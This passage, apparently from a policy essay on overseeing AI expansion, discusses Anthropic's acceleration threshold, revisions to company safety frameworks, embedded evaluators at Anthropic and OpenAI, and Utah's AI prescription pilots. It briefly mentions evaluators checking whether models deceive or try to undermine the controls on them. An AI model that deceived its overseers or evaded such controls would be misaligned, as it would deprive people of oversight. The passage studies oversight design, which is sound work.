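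METR then made its own estimate after working inside the company from August to October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. On that guess, AI alone would have raised the pace to

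1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times

the earlier rate. A threshold of two could therefore be met or missed depending on whether it counts all progress or only the part due to AI, and on the period used for comparison. An overseer who wanted to expand could choose the favourable definition without misreporting anything.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The threshold allows this because it covers expected as well as observed acceleration.

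Outside scrutiny may have made Anthropic more forthcoming, much as an approaching handover did for the loan officers in Argentina. But the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and companies that mislead investors risk being sued. Its expectations may also have changed. The order of events is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

Anthropic continued with its share sale. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, gives an estimated price of $70 to $78 a share, which would raise between $56 billion and $62.5 billion before fees. Continuing the sale suggests that the threshold has so far worked more as a reason to disclose information than as a stopping rule. It does not show that Anthropic ignored a warning, because the company had planned the sale before it announced that it had met the threshold. In *Anthropic Files Its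 S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the October version of the filing that the company would not slow down on its own.

Anthropic's board includes something like a separate approver. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. If those directors voted on major expansions, their incentives would differ from those of executives and shareholders. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and regards the trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

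### Whether a revised threshold shows learning or escalation

AI companies have changed their safety policies several times. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, committed it to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. In May 2025, about a week before it first released a model under stricter security rules, it narrowed those rules so that they no longer required protection against model theft by the most capable insiders. In February 2026, it replaced the commitment to pause with regular risk reports and published safety goals, partly because it expected less careful rivals not to pause. OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as it publicly announced the change.

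The companies may have made these changes because they were learning. They wrote their first policies before anyone had seen the models they covered. Some requirements probably turned out to be impractical or aimed at the wrong danger, and keeping useless ones would also be a mistake.

The changes may also show escalation. A company can easily accept a strict rule that doesn't yet restrict it, then find reasons to loosen the rule once it would hold up a release. The people revising the rule would often be those who had built the model and promised it to customers or investors, so self-justification, career concerns and organisational pressure would all push them towards loosening it.

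The timing of the May 2025 change fits both explanations, because a company about to apply a rule for the first time is likely to notice its flaws and also has the most to gain from weakening it.

The direction of the changes is slightly more informative. Suppose a company that is learning loosens its rules in half of its revisions, while one that is escalating loosens them in 90%. Four loosened rules in a row would then be

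(0.9 ÷ 0.5)⁴ ≈ 10 times

as likely from the company that is escalating. But if the first rules were mostly too strict, a company that was learning would also loosen them most of the time, and the pattern would show very little. A researcher would need records of how the company made each decision.

| What the records cover | More likely if the company was learning | More likely if it was escalating |
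|---|---|---|
| When staff proposed the change | Before they knew whether the next model would cross the old threshold | After the test results came in |
| The reason | A test or incident showed that the old rule missed the real danger | Complying would have delayed a release |
| The old rule | The company published what it would have required for the new model | Nobody worked this out |
| The new rule | Staff named a result that would still make them hold a release | No plausible result would do so |
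| Who agreed | Someone with no stake in the release | Only people who wanted the release |

No single row would be conclusive. A delay can be a legitimate future cost, and a company may discover a real flaw in a rule only after testing a model against it. But keeping such records would make a company's revisions much easier to defend. The company could also keep the old threshold for models it had already tested and apply the new one only to later models. It could then still learn from testing, but would have much less to gain from loosening a rule at the last moment.

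### Outside reviewers inside AI companies

An outsider would need access to the company's internal documents to check such records. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information is too sensitive to publish, so the company wants outsiders to examine it and report their conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data or model designs. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

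Redactions can still remove a lot of evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it had described in October. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its conclusions and disclose how much they depended on redacted material, but readers have little means of checking them.

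OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with four assessors, each of which has a narrow task. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether the company's tests capture behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them.

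Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms for publishing. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also calls the pilot much more restrictive than that promise.

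The table matches these arrangements, and the legal duties and thresholds, to the remedies they most resemble.

| Arrangement | Who can hold or stop the program | Closest tested remedy | Evidence for that remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duty to suspend risky systems (from December 2027) | The organisation using the system | Stopping rule | Moderate for stopping sooner, weak for better judgement |
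| US duty to discontinue non-compliant AI | The agency, with waivers from its chief AI officer | Stopping rule | The same, though the rule tests compliance rather than results |
| Anthropic's research threshold | Executives and the board | Stopping rule, if reaching it holds something back | The same, and weaker if the company can revise it freely |
| METR at Anthropic | Executives and the board | Outside consultant, with some of the effect of scheduled rotation | Weak to moderate for consultants; strong at one bank for rotation |
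| OpenAI's four assessors | Executives and the board | Outside consultant | Weak to moderate |

None of the outside reviewers can refuse an expansion, so Berg's strong results for second approvers do not apply to them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions, and the right motives. METR's staff at Anthropic may have more relevant knowledge than any previous outside reviewers, but they lack the power to intervene. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. Customers might trust a company more because reviewers work there, even if its executives ignore what the reviewers find.

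The reviewers could do more good by changing what employees report. In Hertzberg and colleagues' model, an officer admits to a problem if someone else is likely enough to find it. A resident reviewer who can read internal messages and talk to staff raises the chance of discovery for everyone in the company. A six-week review raises it less, because an employee with bad news can wait for the reviewers to leave. If this reasoning is right, long or unannounced reviews would work better than short ones with fixed dates, and directors should see the full findings before they vote on an expansion, even when the public sees a redacted version.

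Money could weaken the arrangement. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, apart from free use of the company's models. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding such work and no standards for what reviewers should see or how they should report it. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so its interests do not clearly oppose a developer's.

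### Utah's pilot of AI acne prescriptions

Utah has an expansion schedule that uses some of these remedies. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the system's decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

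The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, so most mistakes should do limited harm. That makes acne a sensible place to learn whether such a system works. But each stage of the schedule gives the system more autonomy, so each is a decision to expand it. If the pilot advances based only on the number of patients, the state will have made those decisions before seeing any results.

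A stopping rule would make each stage depend on what the physicians find. Suppose the state would accept a 2% error rate in prescriptions but not 10%. It could hold the pilot at the first stage if physicians rejected six or more of the first 100 prescriptions. A system with a 2% error rate would be held back only 1.5% of the time, and one with a 10% error rate would pass only 5.8% of the time. A system with a 5% error rate would still pass about 62% of the time, so the rule would detect serious problems but often miss moderate ones.

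Even a perfect start would prove less than it seems to. A system that makes a mistake for one patient in 100 has a

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

chance of making none in the first 100. A dangerous mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500. The state would need the later checks to find such problems, and those are the checks that the schedule reduces. The physicians' attention may also fade, which the state could measure by adding some prescriptions that it knows to be wrong and counting how many they catch.

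The schedule should probably also restart if Nolla replaces the underlying model. The results from the first 500 patients would then be for a system that no longer exists, and physicians checking a small weekly sample might take months to find that the new one is worse. At 20 prescriptions a week, they would need five weeks to repeat the test of 100.

Utah already uses a form of separate approval. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office cannot grant such an agreement unless the industry's regulator joins it. In this case, the regulator was the Division of Professional Licensing. One of the AI office's stated aims is to foster innovation, while the division enforces licensing laws, so the two may disagree in useful ways, like the two approvers in Berg's study.

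But both bodies signed the original agreement, so neither will judge the pilot's results as a newcomer. A physician who took no part in that decision and does not work for Nolla could approve the later stages. The evidence for using a separate approver is weaker than the evidence for the check at entry. Nolla might also promise more at the start if it expected a sceptical outsider to decide later, as the subordinates did in Brüggen and Luft's experiment. The state could guard against that by keeping the company's first forecast of its error rate and publishing it beside the actual rate.

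The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also expires automatically 12 months after the service opens, unless the state extends it. Nolla can change what it offers only through an amendment that all the parties sign. The agreement states that it is not an endorsement of the technology, which gives officials a little less to defend if the pilot goes badly.

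Expiry forces the state to decide, but it may still decide badly. Signing an extension is an action, and Feldman and Wong found that people were more willing to continue when continuing required an action. The state could reduce this risk by deciding now which results would justify an extension, and by considering separately whether to extend the program at its current size and whether to expand it. If the evidence was incomplete after a year, the state could then let patients keep the service for a few more months without loosening the checks.

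An earlier pilot will show what Utah does when an agreement expires. Deseret News (2026) reported in January that the state had approved a 12-month agreement with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. Nine months after announcing that pilot, before it had a full year of results, Utah approved another company's system to write first prescriptions. This was not escalation, because there was no sign that the first pilot was failing and acne treatments carry little risk. But the Utah Department of Commerce describes the 12-month agreements as a way to gather evidence before making policy, and they will be less useful for that if the state grants each new approval before the last pilot has produced results.

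### Objections to using the remedies for AI

Rotating overseers on a schedule could waste expertise. Few people can judge whether an advanced model is safe, and a director who has spent three years with a system knows things that were never written down. The Indian bank's losses after rotation show that losing such knowledge can do harm. However, an organisation can hand the decision to someone new and keep the former director as an adviser. It can also share experts with other organisations, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do with METR, but one group's blind spots could then affect several companies, and a reviewer who wants to keep working with all of them may hesitate to criticise any of them.

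Fixed thresholds also go out of date. In the online forum post *wunan's shortform*, wunan quotes a critic who noted that one Anthropic model was close to the top score on all of the company's tests of AI research ability. Overseers cannot use a test that every new model passes to identify the dangerous ones. The company had also surveyed its heaviest users, whose median answer was that AI doubled their output. wunan did not believe them because people tend to overestimate such gains, and METR's experiment with software developers supports that doubt.

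This objection is strong against a fixed number but weaker against a fixed procedure. An organisation can commit to measuring the same danger with the best test available at the time, and to choosing that test before it sees the new model's score. It can also run the old and new tests on one model, so that a change of test does not hide a change in the result. As with a spending limit, the threshold can trigger a review instead of an automatic closure.

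Competition is a harder problem. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic claims in its October filing that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI can help build better AI. If a company pauses and its rivals do not, it loses customers and the world may be no safer. Those are future consequences, so they belong in the forward-looking test.

| | Rival holds | Rival expands |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds | 6 | 0 |
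| Company expands | 8 | 3 |

Each number is the value to the company, and the rival faces the same choice. Whatever the rival does, the company gains by expanding. Both therefore expand and get 3 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had held. Neither has escalated, because each made the better choice given what the other would do. A new overseer, a stopping rule or an outside reviewer would not change the result, since even an unbiased overseer would expand. Only a regulator or an agreement between the companies could change it.

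An overseer can also use competition as an excuse to expand. Like the claim that the next version will fix the problem, this argument is always available and often true. An overseer who relies on it should be able to name the rival, estimate what the company would lose by waiting a few months, and say what the rival would have to do for the company to hold off. The argument is much weaker outside the companies that build advanced models. A welfare agency does not compete with anyone to answer its claimants' questions, and Utah loses little if another state lets AI prescribe acne cream first.

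Rivals sometimes match each other's restraint too. Anthropic pledged to give outside reviewers employee-level access, and Altman responded by promising the same. Anthropic has also signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with independent auditors. These promises show that companies can agree on scrutiny, but agreeing to slow down would require a far greater sacrifice.

Any of these arrangements could also do harm by stopping a good program. Patients might wait longer for treatment, or an agency might go back to a slower, less accurate service. California's limits on driverless cars raised the same problem. Holding a program at its present size is often better than closing it, because people who already benefit keep the service while the overseer collects evidence.

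A hold still has a price. Suppose an expansion would gain $0.2 million a month if the program is good and lose $1 million a month if it is bad, and a one-month trial would show which it is. Ignoring the cost of the trial, holding for that month is worthwhile if the chance p that the program is bad satisfies

p × $1 million > (1 − p) × $0.2 million,

which means a chance above one in six. An overseer who thinks the chance is one in 20 should expand without waiting. For an AI system whose failure could kill people, the loss would be much larger and a far smaller chance would justify the hold. Overseers should record these estimates whether they hold or expand, and later compare them with what happened. Otherwise an organisation that has become too cautious will look the same in its files as one that has become better at judging its programs.
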